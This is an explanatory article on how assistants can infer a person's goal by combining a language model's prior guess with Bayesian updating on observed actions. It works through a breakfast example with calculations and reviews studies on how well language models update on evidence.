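# When a language model's guess about a person's goal should give way to what the person does

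## Inferring a goal from actions, starting from a language model's guess

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Household robots and software assistants need it because people usually start a task without announcing it. A common approach combines the person's actions with a guess, made before they act, about what people in their situation tend to want. Large language models can supply this guess because they learn from enormous amounts of text about ordinary life.

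Suppose such an assistant works in a kitchen at breakfast time. The language model gives coffee by far the highest probability at that hour, and it is right about most people, but this person wants soup. She takes out the stock, and the assistant starts the coffee machine. She chops carrots, and it sets out a mug. The assistant may well be treating her actions as evidence and updating correctly, but its initial confidence in coffee was so high that these few actions don't change what it does. Some systems have a more basic fault and barely use the evidence. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the right goal in planning puzzles about 44% of the time, whether it saw a tenth of the actions or all of them.

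### From actions back to goals

The usual method is Bayesian inverse planning, which reasons from a person's actions to the goals that would have made them sensible. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, presented the method as an account of how people understand one another's actions, and builders of assistants have since adopted it with few changes.

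It begins with a list of candidate goals, the goals the assistant considers possible. (A goal missing from the list has probability zero, and no action can raise it.) Each candidate gets a probability before the assistant sees the person act, and these probabilities together are the goal prior. Next comes the likelihood, which is the probability that the person would take the observed action if they had a given goal. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

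P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The assistant computes the product for every candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one. These results are the posterior, which is the probability of each goal given the observed actions.

The method needs a prior. Baker and colleagues call the inverse problem ill-posed, meaning that actions alone do not determine the goal. In one of their examples, a chef who sends for two raw eggs may be making a frittata or a soufflé. If the chef is equally likely to send for eggs under both goals, the likelihoods cancel, and any difference between the goals' posterior probabilities comes from the prior.

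The likelihood needs a model of how people choose what to do. People mostly do things that help, with some slips and detours, and the standard way to write this down is the softmax:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action for that goal) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all available actions

"Value" here measures how well an action serves the goal. For Baker and colleagues, it is the negative of the expected cost of reaching the goal, so a step along a short route has a higher value than a step along a long one. The number β measures how reliably a person picks actions that serve their goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) calls it the rationality parameter. Their assistant, CLIPS, uses this formula, as does *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025).

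To see what β does, suppose the person in the kitchen can next take out the stock, fill the coffee machine, or open the cupboard that holds the oats and the bread. An action has value 1 if it serves her goal and 0 if it does not, and β is 1.1, so exp(β) is about 3. Someone who wants soup then takes out the stock with probability 3 ÷ (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. Someone who wants coffee will most likely fill the machine, and takes out the stock with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 3 + 1) = 0.2. The probability of taking out the stock is also 0.2 for someone who wants porridge or toast, since opening the cupboard is the useful action for both.

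So the person is three times as likely to take out the stock if she wants to make soup as if she has any other goal. That factor of three is the likelihood ratio, which here equals exp(β). At β = 0, she takes each action a third of the time whatever she wants, so the ratio is 1 and her actions carry no information about her goal. At β = 3, the two probabilities are about 0.91 and 0.045, and the ratio is about 20. The more sensibly an assistant assumes people act, the more it can therefore learn from a single action. But as Baker and colleagues point out, a high β fits people very well when they go straight for their goal and very badly when they wander.

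In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked spots. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each spot was to be the destination. Across 99 such animations, the version of the model that best matched the ratings had β set to 2.0 and allowed the goal to change along the way. This is decent support for the idea that observers interpret simple movement by inverse planning, but much weaker evidence about cooks. The value of 2.0 can't be carried over to a kitchen, because the size of β depends on the units of value.

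Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, argue that the softmax treats mistakes as random slips, whereas people often go wrong because they have planned only a few steps ahead. In one of their puzzles, a player wants a gem behind locked doors and uses a key to get closer to it, although reaching the gem requires collecting two other keys first. An observer using the softmax counts that mistake as evidence against the true goal. Their method models the short-sighted planning directly, so it infers the right goal even from a failed plan. The plain softmax is enough to show how a prior and a handful of actions trade off, but its errors tend to involve people who do things in an odd order.

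### Why a language model supplies the prior

Many inverse-planning systems have used only a short list of goals, written by the researcher, with an equal probability for each. CLIPS uses a uniform prior, which is reasonable in its setting. In one of its two test worlds, the goal is one of four coloured gems, and nothing known about people in general makes one colour more likely than another.

In a kitchen, twenty ingredients allow more than a million combinations. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps people cook, and treats the set of possible goals as effectively unbounded. Hardly anyone would eat most of those combinations. Giving every combination the same starting probability would make coffee at breakfast no more likely than thousands of dishes nobody wants.

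Computation is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *Research Statement* (Zhi Xuan, 2024) describes a method that proposes plausible goals from what the person has achieved so far, then checks them against the person's actions. It matches the accuracy of exact Bayesian inference over as many as 800 goals. Getting a sensible starting probability for each goal is harder. The best source would be the person's own past breakfasts, but there is no record of any on the first morning.

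A language model can supply both a list of hypotheses and a prior over them in one reply, with very little effort from the designer. A separate calculation can then use them. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) describe to the model a man called Bob who is walking through a food court with three restaurants. They ask for 20 hypotheses about his tastes, as mutually exclusive as possible, with a probability for each. However, their main results on this task come from giving the model's hypotheses equal probabilities, so they are better evidence for letting a language model write the list than for trusting its probabilities.

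*Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Lunis and colleagues, 2023) argues that Bayesian models of goal inference have mostly worked with small, fixed sets of goals, which leaves open how people infer goals in complex surroundings. The paper suggests that people bring informed expectations about which goals fit which context. To imitate those expectations, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave language models a description of the context and built the models' guesses into an inverse planner. The planner used the guesses both as its prior and as proposals for which goals to consider at all.

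The language models were "usefully informative" compared with a structural baseline prior, which was presumably built from the form goals can take, without knowledge of which goals people commonly have. The result appeared only as a conference abstract, which gives no figures, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted a stand-in for the statistical knowledge that human observers use, and a faithful stand-in will miss the same things those observers miss. For example, most people watching a stranger in a kitchen at seven in the morning would also guess that the stranger wants coffee.

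Gelpí and colleagues raise a related worry, that a language model may propose biased or stereotypical hypotheses that then become entrenched. They are mainly concerned about harm to marginalised groups, but the same mechanism explains why the person eating soup keeps getting coffee.

### The kitchen example

In this numerical example, the candidate goals are coffee, porridge, toast and soup. Two invented priors each represent an answer a language model might give when asked what someone wants at breakfast.

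| Goal | Prior A | Prior B | Probability of each observed action under this goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Porridge | 0.07 | 0.0079 | 0.2 |
| Toast | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Soup | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.6 |

The person wants soup throughout. Each of her actions, like taking out the stock, has probability 0.6 if her goal is soup and 0.2 if it is anything else. She is an idiosyncratic user, meaning someone whose goal has a very low prior probability.

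The two priors' probabilities for soup, which are the ones that matter to her, differ by a factor of a hundred. Their probabilities for coffee differ by only 0.09, so most readers would sum up either prior as "almost certainly coffee".

Real actions vary more than these in how strongly they point to a goal. Chopping carrots is stronger evidence for soup than putting a pan of water on the stove, which suits porridge just as well. Some actions provide almost no evidence. Gelpí and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, on a work trip in a small town that has only fast food, coffee and doughnuts. If she eats fast food there, a colleague learns almost nothing about her tastes, because she would probably have done the same whatever she liked. Holding every action at 0.6 and 0.2 ignores these differences so that any change in the result comes from the prior.

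Now the person takes out the stock. For each goal, the assistant multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Under prior A, the four products add up to 0.204, and the assistant divides each product by that total to get the posterior. The last column shows the posteriors under prior B, where the total is 0.20004.

| Goal | Prior A × likelihood | Posterior from A | Posterior from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.180 | 0.882 | 0.9898 |
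| Porridge | 0.07 × 0.2 = 0.014 | 0.069 | 0.0079 |
| Toast | 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| Soup | 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.0003 |

The probability of soup nearly triples under prior A and triples under prior B, while the probability of coffee hardly changes. The action triples the odds of soup against coffee in both cases, from 1:90 to 1:30 under prior A and from 1:9,900 to 1:3,300 under prior B. The posterior then serves as the prior for her next action, which triples the odds again, so the number of actions it takes for soup to overtake coffee depends on how far behind it started.

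The assistant still has to act in the meantime. CLIPS chooses the help with the lowest expected cost under the posterior, and a kitchen assistant could follow the same rule. If every wrong breakfast is equally bad, the assistant should make the most probable one. After one action under prior A, coffee is wrong with probability 0.118 and soup with probability 0.971, so the assistant makes coffee.

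That is the correct decision given the assistant's numbers. Prior A might be accurate for the population. If one person in a hundred wants soup at breakfast, and people behave as the likelihoods assume, then only about three in a hundred of those who take out the stock are making soup. But the assistant is helping the same person every day, and if it starts each morning from the same prior, it will be wrong about her each morning, however often it is right about other people.

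Replacing the language model's guess with an equal prior of 0.25 on each goal would fix this. One soup-like action would then raise the probability of soup to 0.5, compared with 0.029 under prior A. But the inference would be worse for the typical person. When someone who wants coffee fills the machine, the probability of coffee is 0.96 under prior A and only 0.5 under the equal prior. The gap is even wider before that first action, when the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.25.

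A designer can keep the language model's guess and still try to get her breakfast right in three ways. Tempering raises the prior's probabilities to a power between 0 and 1 and rescales them, which flattens the prior without changing the order of the goals. Mixing averages the language model's prior with a second one, such as one that gives every goal equal probability or one fitted to people's actual choices. The assistant can also ask her, as the cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues does when it is uncertain enough about the goal to justify interrupting.

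## Counting the actions a prior can withstand

Before changing the prior, a designer needs to know how long the unmodified assistant would take to get to soup. Each action multiplies the odds of soup against coffee by its likelihood ratio. Logarithms turn that multiplication into a sum:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + ln(likelihood ratio of action 1) + ln(likelihood ratio of action 2) + …

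The total starts below zero because coffee is ahead, and soup takes the lead when it rises above zero. If every action has the same likelihood ratio, that happens once the number of actions, n, is large enough:

n > ln(prior odds of coffee against soup) ÷ ln(likelihood ratio)

Under prior A, the odds are 90 to 1 in favor of coffee over soup. Soup becomes more probable than coffee once n exceeds ln 90 / ln 3 = 4.50 / 1.10, or about 4.1, so it takes five soup-like actions. After four, coffee is still ahead, by 0.50 to 0.45. After five, soup is ahead by 0.71 to 0.26.

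Under prior B the odds are 9,900 to 1. The natural log of 9,900 is 9.20, so n has to exceed 8.4. Coffee still leads by 0.60 to 0.40 after eight actions and loses its lead at the ninth.

Soup starts 110 times further behind under prior B, but it needs only four more actions to take the lead, because each action triples the odds of soup relative to coffee. Even if the prior gave soup one chance in a million and coffee 0.99, soup would lead after 13 actions. Whether soup takes the lead soon enough depends on the task, since a simple soup may be on the stove before the ninth action.

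Five and nine are also best cases, since they assume that every action is soup-like. Someone who wants soup takes a soup-like action only 60% of the time. Another 20% of her actions look like coffee, and each of these cancels one soup-like action. The remaining 20%, at the cupboard, favour neither. Each action therefore adds a net 0.4 of a soup-like action on average, so it takes an average of 12.5 actions for soup to overtake coffee under prior A and 22.5 under prior B.

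### How much one action is worth

The likelihood ratio of a soup-like action is exp(β), and its logarithm is β, the person's assumed rationality. For a given prior, β therefore determines how many such actions the prior can withstand.

| β | Likelihood ratio | Soup-like actions needed, prior A | Soup-like actions needed, prior B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | never enough | never enough |
| 0.55 | 1.7 | 9 | 17 |
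| 1.1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 4 |

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, give a good reason not to assume a high β just to let the assistant change its mind quickly. They simulated people guiding a robot through grid worlds, and compared a β fitted to each person with a default of 1. Assuming too high a β did a lot of damage when people acted erratically, much more than assuming too low a β did. The probability of a mistake under the person's true goal shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the robot treats mistakes as strong evidence for a different goal.

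They advise guessing a low β when in doubt. But their argument that a low β is harmless with people who make no mistakes assumes a uniform prior, and prior A is far from uniform. Halving β from 1.1 to 0.55 makes the soup drinker wait for nine actions instead of five.

A designer can use different values of β for different actions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β according to how reliable each piece of feedback is likely to be when people choose between a language model's answers. The same idea would let a kitchen assistant give more weight to a deliberate act, like opening the stock, than to an absent-minded one.

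An action that suits coffee and soup equally well, like putting water on to heat, has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds ln 1 = 0 to the total. Ten actions that each favour soup slightly, with a ratio of 1.1, have a combined ratio of about 2.6, which is less than the ratio of 3 from taking out the stock once.

Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, measured the difference with 95 people who watched a player push boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban and judged which of two spots the player was aiming for. On one set of maps, their average confidence in one of the spots was 0.56 before any move. The player then made two forced moves and one free step. A step towards that spot raised confidence to 0.81, and a step towards the other lowered it to 0.24. If these ratings are treated as probabilities, the free step had a likelihood ratio of a little over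 3 in favour of the spot when it was towards it, and about 4 against when it was towards the other. On some of the maps designed to make the moves uninformative, confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.58 at most, a ratio of about 1.4.

When Zhang and colleagues fitted models to these judgments, changing the likelihood mattered far more than changing the prior. That shouldn't reassure anyone about prior A, because their viewers chose between two goals and started with mild preferences, which the actions could easily outweigh.

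A long stretch of behaviour can stay ambiguous. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) animated a robot and a piece of cheese that each want to reach a tile on a kitchen floor. The robot also wants to help the cheese. In the first animation, it walks to its own tile, as an indifferent robot would, and an observer using the softmax likelihood is still unsure at the end whether it wants to help. In the second, whose actions Chandra and colleagues selected to make the helpfulness obvious, the robot pushes the cheese along and the observer is confident from the start.

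Researchers who redesign environments to make goals easier to recognise can measure this delay by "worst-case distinctiveness", the largest number of actions someone can take before revealing their goal (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, 2024). *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) gives an example in which an agent can move up four times while both of its possible goals remain open. If coffee and soup shared four opening steps, prior A would hold until the ninth action instead of the fifth. Kasumba and colleagues reduce the delay by rearranging environments, including a simulated kitchen where the goals are recipes. At home, storing the stock well away from the coffee might also reduce it.

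How much an action changes an observer's guess also depends on what mistakes the observer expects people to make. In one maze tested by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a player first picks up a key that suggests they want the yellow gem, then turns back for a second key that only the blue gem requires. Human judges switched their guess to blue, as did the method that models short-sighted planning. The softmax observer kept giving yellow a high probability because, under its assumptions, undoing one's own steps is a fairly common mistake.

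### Three things "yielding" can mean

So far, we have counted the prior as giving way when coffee stops being the most probable goal. The person in the kitchen cares more about when the assistant stops making coffee and when it starts helping with soup. If the assistant has to make some breakfast, and every wrong breakfast is equally bad, all three happen at the fifth action. If the assistant can also wait, they happen at different times.

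Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out the rule for LookOut, a program that read incoming email and decided whether to open the user's calendar. Help can be wanted or unwanted, and the program can give it or hold back, which makes four outcomes. The designer assigns a utility to each. Setting the expected utility of helping equal to that of doing nothing, and solving for the probability, gives a threshold:

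p* = cost of unwanted help ÷ (cost of unwanted help + benefit of wanted help)

Both quantities are measured against doing nothing. The program should help when the probability that the user wants help is above p*.

Suppose an unwanted breakfast does four times as much harm as a wanted one does good, whichever breakfast it is. Then p* is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and prior A gives the following choices.

| Soup-like actions so far | Probability of coffee | Probability of soup | What the assistant does |
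|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.01 | makes coffee |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.03 | makes coffee |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | makes coffee |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.21 | waits |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | waits |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.71 | waits |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.88 | helps with soup |

The assistant stops working on coffee at the third action, although coffee remains the most likely goal until the fifth, and it starts on soup at the sixth. Under prior B, these changes happen at the eighth, ninth and tenth actions. Waiting spares her some unwanted coffee, but under prior B the assistant starts waiting only after she has taken seven actions.

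The threshold p* depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is worse when someone is absorbed in another task, which raises p*, and that going without help is worse when they are in a hurry, which lowers it. If the person in the kitchen is late for work and p* drops to 0.6, the assistant stops making coffee at the fourth action and starts making soup at the fifth.

Different kinds of help can also have different thresholds. A wasted cup of coffee matters little, but chopping her vegetables for a soup she doesn't want is harder to undo. With p* at 0.3 for coffee and 0.9 for soup, the assistant keeps making coffee through the fourth action, does nothing after the fifth and sixth, and starts helping with the soup at the seventh. LookOut could also ask the user, usually when the probability was too high to favour waiting but too low to favour acting.

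### When the prior needs no correction

Four unwanted coffees for one soup drinker don't by themselves show that the prior is too strong. Suppose prior A matches how often people want each breakfast, and people act as the likelihoods assume. Over 100,000 mornings, each with a different person, about 1,000 people want soup and 90,000 want coffee.

About 130 soup drinkers (1,000 × 0.6⁴) and about 144 coffee drinkers (90,000 × 0.2⁴) begin with four soup-like actions in a row. The coffee drinkers are still the larger group because there were so many of them to start with, so an assistant that switched to soup at that point would disappoint more people than it helped. After a fifth soup-like action, about 78 soup drinkers and 29 coffee drinkers remain, and the assistant should switch. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, so an assistant that follows it already abandons its initial guess at the right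 point.

Posterior odds can stay accurate even when they determine when to stop collecting data. This matters for an assistant that keeps checking the posterior and acts when it crosses a threshold, which might otherwise seem to be taking advantage of lucky streaks. Statisticians have argued over a similar worry about researchers who keep collecting data until a result looks convincing. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) repeated a simulation in which a hypothesis with posterior odds of 3.5 to 1, for example, was true 3.5 times as often as false. In the original study, this still held when sampling continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) examines this property, called calibration, for arbitrary stopping rules.

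However, the simulation draws its cases from the prior. de Heide and Grünwald stress that the guarantee means much less for a prior chosen for convenience and used more as a tool than as a belief about the world. A similar concern applies to a language model's goal prior until someone compares it with real people, because the actual frequency of breakfasts may not match it.

Flattening an accurate prior does harm too. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) reports a simulation of tests that compare two options and stop when the expected loss from choosing one falls to a chosen limit. The average loss exactly equaled that limit with an accurate prior and exceeded it with a flat one. In the kitchen example, a model with an equal prior on the four goals would switch to soup after one soup-like action. Over those 100,000 mornings, it would switch for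 18,000 people who wanted coffee in order to help 600 who wanted soup.

The likelihood also has to be right. Suppose prior A is accurate and β is really 1.1, but the assistant assumes 3. After two soup-like actions, it gives soup a probability of 0.80, when the correct figure is 0.08. The assistant gives up the prior too early, and weakening the prior would make the error worse.

Even a good estimate of β isn't enough if the person changes her behaviour because of the assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that when a human and a robot work together, the likelihood of an action depends on the human's whole way of acting. If she knows the assistant is watching, she may put the stock on the counter as a hint, and that action is then much stronger evidence than it would be if she thought she was alone. The assistant's help can also change what she wants. She may drink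 the coffee because it is already in front of her. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) describes this kind of adaptation as a problem no earlier work addresses.

### The person with the rare goal

Accuracy over 100,000 mornings does little to help someone who wants soup. Calibration is an average over people, and the errors fall mostly on those whose goals are rare. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes this criticism of models trained on pooled preferences, where high average satisfaction can hide the people they serve badly.

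The gap can be large. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict which of two answers a particular user will prefer. These preferences concern the style of answers, not goals inferred from actions. On one dataset, standard training gave 79% accuracy for users with the majority's preferences and 31% for the minority, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Giving the minority's data more weight in training raised their accuracy to 73% and lowered the majority's by about two points. Their proposed method reached 74% for the minority with almost no loss of accuracy for the majority.

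Much of the unfairness in trained models is avoidable because those models failed to learn things that were in their data. But an assistant with an accurate prior and likelihood has no such failures to correct, so if it offers soup sooner, some coffee drinkers get soup they don't want.

A designer may still think that trade worthwhile, perhaps because the same few people always lose. The natural way to act on that view is to give some errors more weight. If failing a soup drinker counts five times as much as failing a coffee drinker, an assistant that must make one or the other should switch to soup once soup's probability is more than a fifth of coffee's. Under prior A, that happens at the third action instead of the fifth. The assistant still gives soup its correct probability of 0.21 at that point, which it needs for other decisions, such as whether to ask.

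The complaint is stronger when the assistant sees the same person every day. Imagine a town where one person in a hundred wants soup every morning, and another where everybody wants soup on one morning in a hundred. On the first day, prior A correctly gives soup a probability of 0.01 in both towns. Once the assistant has seen someone make and eat soup, the correct probability that she wants it at her next breakfast is close to 1 in the first town and still 0.01 in the second. Going back to prior A each morning is therefore a mistake in the first town and right in the second, but a language model that gives one set of breakfast probabilities doesn't distinguish between them.

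## Choosing what does the updating: a separate calculation or the language model itself

The counts of five and nine actions were calculated for a system in which the language model supplies the prior and a separate program multiplies it by the likelihood after every action. This method is called explicit updating. The alternative is in-context updating, in which the designer puts the person's actions into the prompt and the model revises its guess itself.

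In-context updating is easier to build. Nobody has to list the candidate goals or work out how probable each action is under each of them, and the model can respond to actions that no designer planned for, such as sniffing the milk and putting it back. The drawback is that the designer has no prior to adjust. Tempering and mixing both need one that someone can write down and feed into a calculation. A designer can ask an in-context assistant for its probabilities before the person acts, and can flatten the numbers it gives, but nothing makes the model start from the flattened numbers when it next reads the prompt. The choice of updating method therefore comes before the choice of remedy. (Agentic-Priors, covered in the next section, compares the two methods directly.)

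In-context updating would still be a reasonable choice if language models weighed evidence roughly according to Bayes' rule. GPT-4o's flat 44% accuracy on planning puzzles suggests that some don't. Simpler tasks show more clearly what goes wrong.

### When an option's name outweighs its results

In *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), a language model chooses one of three options on each of ten turns and sees the reward after each choice. The reward is 75 for the best option, 50 for the middle one and 25 for the worst. In the version without noise, the evidence is about as clear as it can be, because each option always gives the same reward and trying it once reveals its value.

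Austin and colleagues then varied the options' names. In one version, the model recommends clothes, and the prompt describes the user's preferences and the weather. With helpful labels, the best option in warm weather has a name like "tank top" and the worst has a name like "heavy parka". With misleading labels, the two names are swapped, so the best option in the heat is the parka, an unusual preference like wanting soup at breakfast.

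The score is normalized regret, which is the reward the model missed by not always picking the best option, divided by the most it could have missed. Zero is perfect, and 1 means picking the worst option every time. Austin and colleagues' baseline was UCB1, a classical algorithm that receives the rewards but not the names. It tries each option once and then stays with the best, so it misses 25 in reward on the middle option and 50 on the worst, out of a possible 500, for a score of 0.15.

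| Model | Labels | No warning | Warning about labels | Warning and instruction to explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | helpful | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-32B | misleading | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | helpful | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | misleading | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | helpful | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | misleading | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

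All three models beat UCB1 when the labels were helpful and did far worse than UCB1 when they were misleading. Qwen can solve the task without helpful labels, since its regret was 0.16 when the labels were random strings. OLMo's regret with random strings was 0.47, so part of its poor performance is not due to commonsense expectations. Gemini did well with misleading labels in the other tasks, where its regret was never above 0.27. Some of its lead may be because it had no limit on reasoning length, while Qwen and OLMo were limited to 150 tokens.

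Warning the models that the names might be misleading helped Gemini a great deal and the other two very little. In a farming version of the task, Qwen's regret with misleading labels rose from 0.28 to 0.45 after the warning. Adding an instruction to explore helped Qwen and OLMo much more, but made performance somewhat worse when the labels were right. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the small differences in the table may be chance.

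The way feedback is expressed can apparently matter as much as its content. When Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, which made them all negative but left the gaps between options unchanged, OLMo's regret with misleading clothing labels fell from 0.91 to 0.38.

These results probably overstate the problem for goal inference. In the clothing task, the model learns only about the options it picks, and with misleading labels Qwen tried an average of 1.4 of the three. It mostly failed to look for the evidence. A kitchen assistant sees the stock come out regardless of what it does, though it could still misjudge that evidence.

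### Stereotypes against what users have stated

An assistant can also fail to retain what a user plainly states, even though a plain statement is the strongest possible evidence. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated conversations in which a user begins by stating their age, gender, race or socio-economic status. Over six more rounds, the user asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people stereotypically associate with a different group. For example, a man might ask about clothing design.

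Neplenbroek and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's internal activations which group it had assigned to the user. When the topics were neutral, the models mostly retained the group the user had stated. When the topics were stereotypically linked to a different group, Gemma 2 9B often failed to retain it. For non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe predicted the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B retained the stated group more often, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender in up to 39% of cases.

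This experiment measures beliefs about demographics, and beliefs about a person's goals may behave differently. The errors are also partly opposite, since the kitchen assistant makes too little of what the person does, while Gemma made too much of a few hobbies. But in both cases an association the model learned in training outweighs better evidence about the individual. If the person in the kitchen says she is making soup, an in-context assistant might still return to guessing coffee a few minutes later because it is seven in the morning.

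When the simulated user asked "What is my gender?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group, so direct questions did not reveal the fault. But when the user asked for something that depended on gender only indirectly, such as personal advice, Gemma's answers mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often than after neutral conversations.

Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected the models by adding the probe's weights for the stated group to the activations. This works because the user has already given the right answer. When users had stated nothing, pushing the models towards "no information" worked much less well, and some answers became more stereotyped. An assistant that hasn't yet worked out that someone wants soup faces this harder case.

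### Training a model to update

Perhaps a language model can learn to update properly. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A simulated user has one of five attitudes to each feature, from strongly preferring low values to strongly preferring high ones. This gives 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to all four features.

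For comparison, Qiu and colleagues built an explicit Bayesian assistant. It starts with equal probability on all 624 sets of preferences and rules out those that don't fit the user's choices. On new sets of flights, it predicted the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Most of the language models hardly improved after the first round. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 37% after both the first round and the fifth. The best of the eight, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% to 58%, and people who played the assistant went from 39% to 47%. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the conversation to 30 rounds made a meaningful difference. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

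Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. The untrained models did well with them from the first round but didn't improve after that. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to people's predictable tastes, such as preferring cheaper flights. So these models, much like the breakfast assistant, make a first guess that suits most people but learn little about anyone it doesn't suit.

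To fix this, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on conversations where the Bayesian assistant made the recommendations. For comparison, they fine-tuned copies of the models on conversations where an assistant always gave the right answer. Each cell below gives accuracy after one round and after five.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses |
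|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

Imitating the Bayesian assistant, which is often wrong, works better than imitating one that is always right. This is probably because the right answer in an early round depends on preferences the user hasn't revealed yet, so the model can't learn to work it out from the conversation. The Bayesian assistant's guess depends only on what the user has done so far. The skill also carried over to tasks outside the training data. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% at recommending real products in a simulated web shop, where it is hard to write down every possible preference.

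With the human users, the trained models did better than the explicit Bayesian assistant. People's choices didn't always match their stated preferences, but the Bayesian assistant's likelihood treated any choice that didn't fit a set of preferences as impossible under them. This amounts to an infinite β, so one careless choice could permanently rule out the person's true preferences. A softmax likelihood with a moderate β might have narrowed the gap.

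A model that gives better recommendations may have learned to form beliefs and act on them, or it may have found a shortcut. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, looked inside the trained models, mainly Gemma. They used probes to decode each model's beliefs about the user, meaning the probabilities its activations encode for each preference. Then they overwrote part of those activations with a pattern that represented, for example, a strong preference for low prices. In 77% of cases, the Bayesian-trained model's recommendation changed or stayed the same as the new belief implied (weighting both kinds of case equally). The figure for the model trained on right answers was 52%, close to chance.

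They also passed the decoded beliefs to an ordinary calculation that picked the flight with the highest expected utility. With beliefs from the Bayesian-trained model, the calculation agreed with the full Bayesian assistant 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the model's own recommendations. With beliefs from the model trained on right answers, it agreed 78% of the time, compared with 69% for that model's own recommendations. So Bayesian training largely fixes the step from belief to recommendation, and most of the remaining error is in the beliefs.

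Models without this training can be seriously weak at acting on their beliefs. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that acting optimally on the beliefs decoded from a model would have improved its payoff in about 95% of games. The beliefs also became less consistent with Bayesian updating as the interaction went on, and depended too heavily on the earliest and latest observations. An assistant that helps the same person all morning would be at risk of both problems.

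In Qiu and colleagues' main experiments, the Bayesian teacher initially assigned equal probability to every set of user preferences, and every set was equally common. Training on this setup gives a model good practice at learning from a blank start but less at abandoning a confident expectation. Qiu and colleagues found that teachers with other priors produced similar accuracy on the flight task. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many contrary actions by the person making soup it would take to overturn a belief as strong as "coffee at breakfast".

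A designer can also use a model without further training and move part of its work to a separate calculation. Qiu and colleagues asked such models to rate the user's preferences and fed the ratings into an external calculation, which gave better recommendations than the models gave directly. Here the model still does the updating, and only the final choice is made outside it. Lin (2026), in *AdaptFuse*, moves the Bayesian inference itself outside the model and finds that this can replace fine-tuning in personalized recommendation, without storing or training on sensitive user data.

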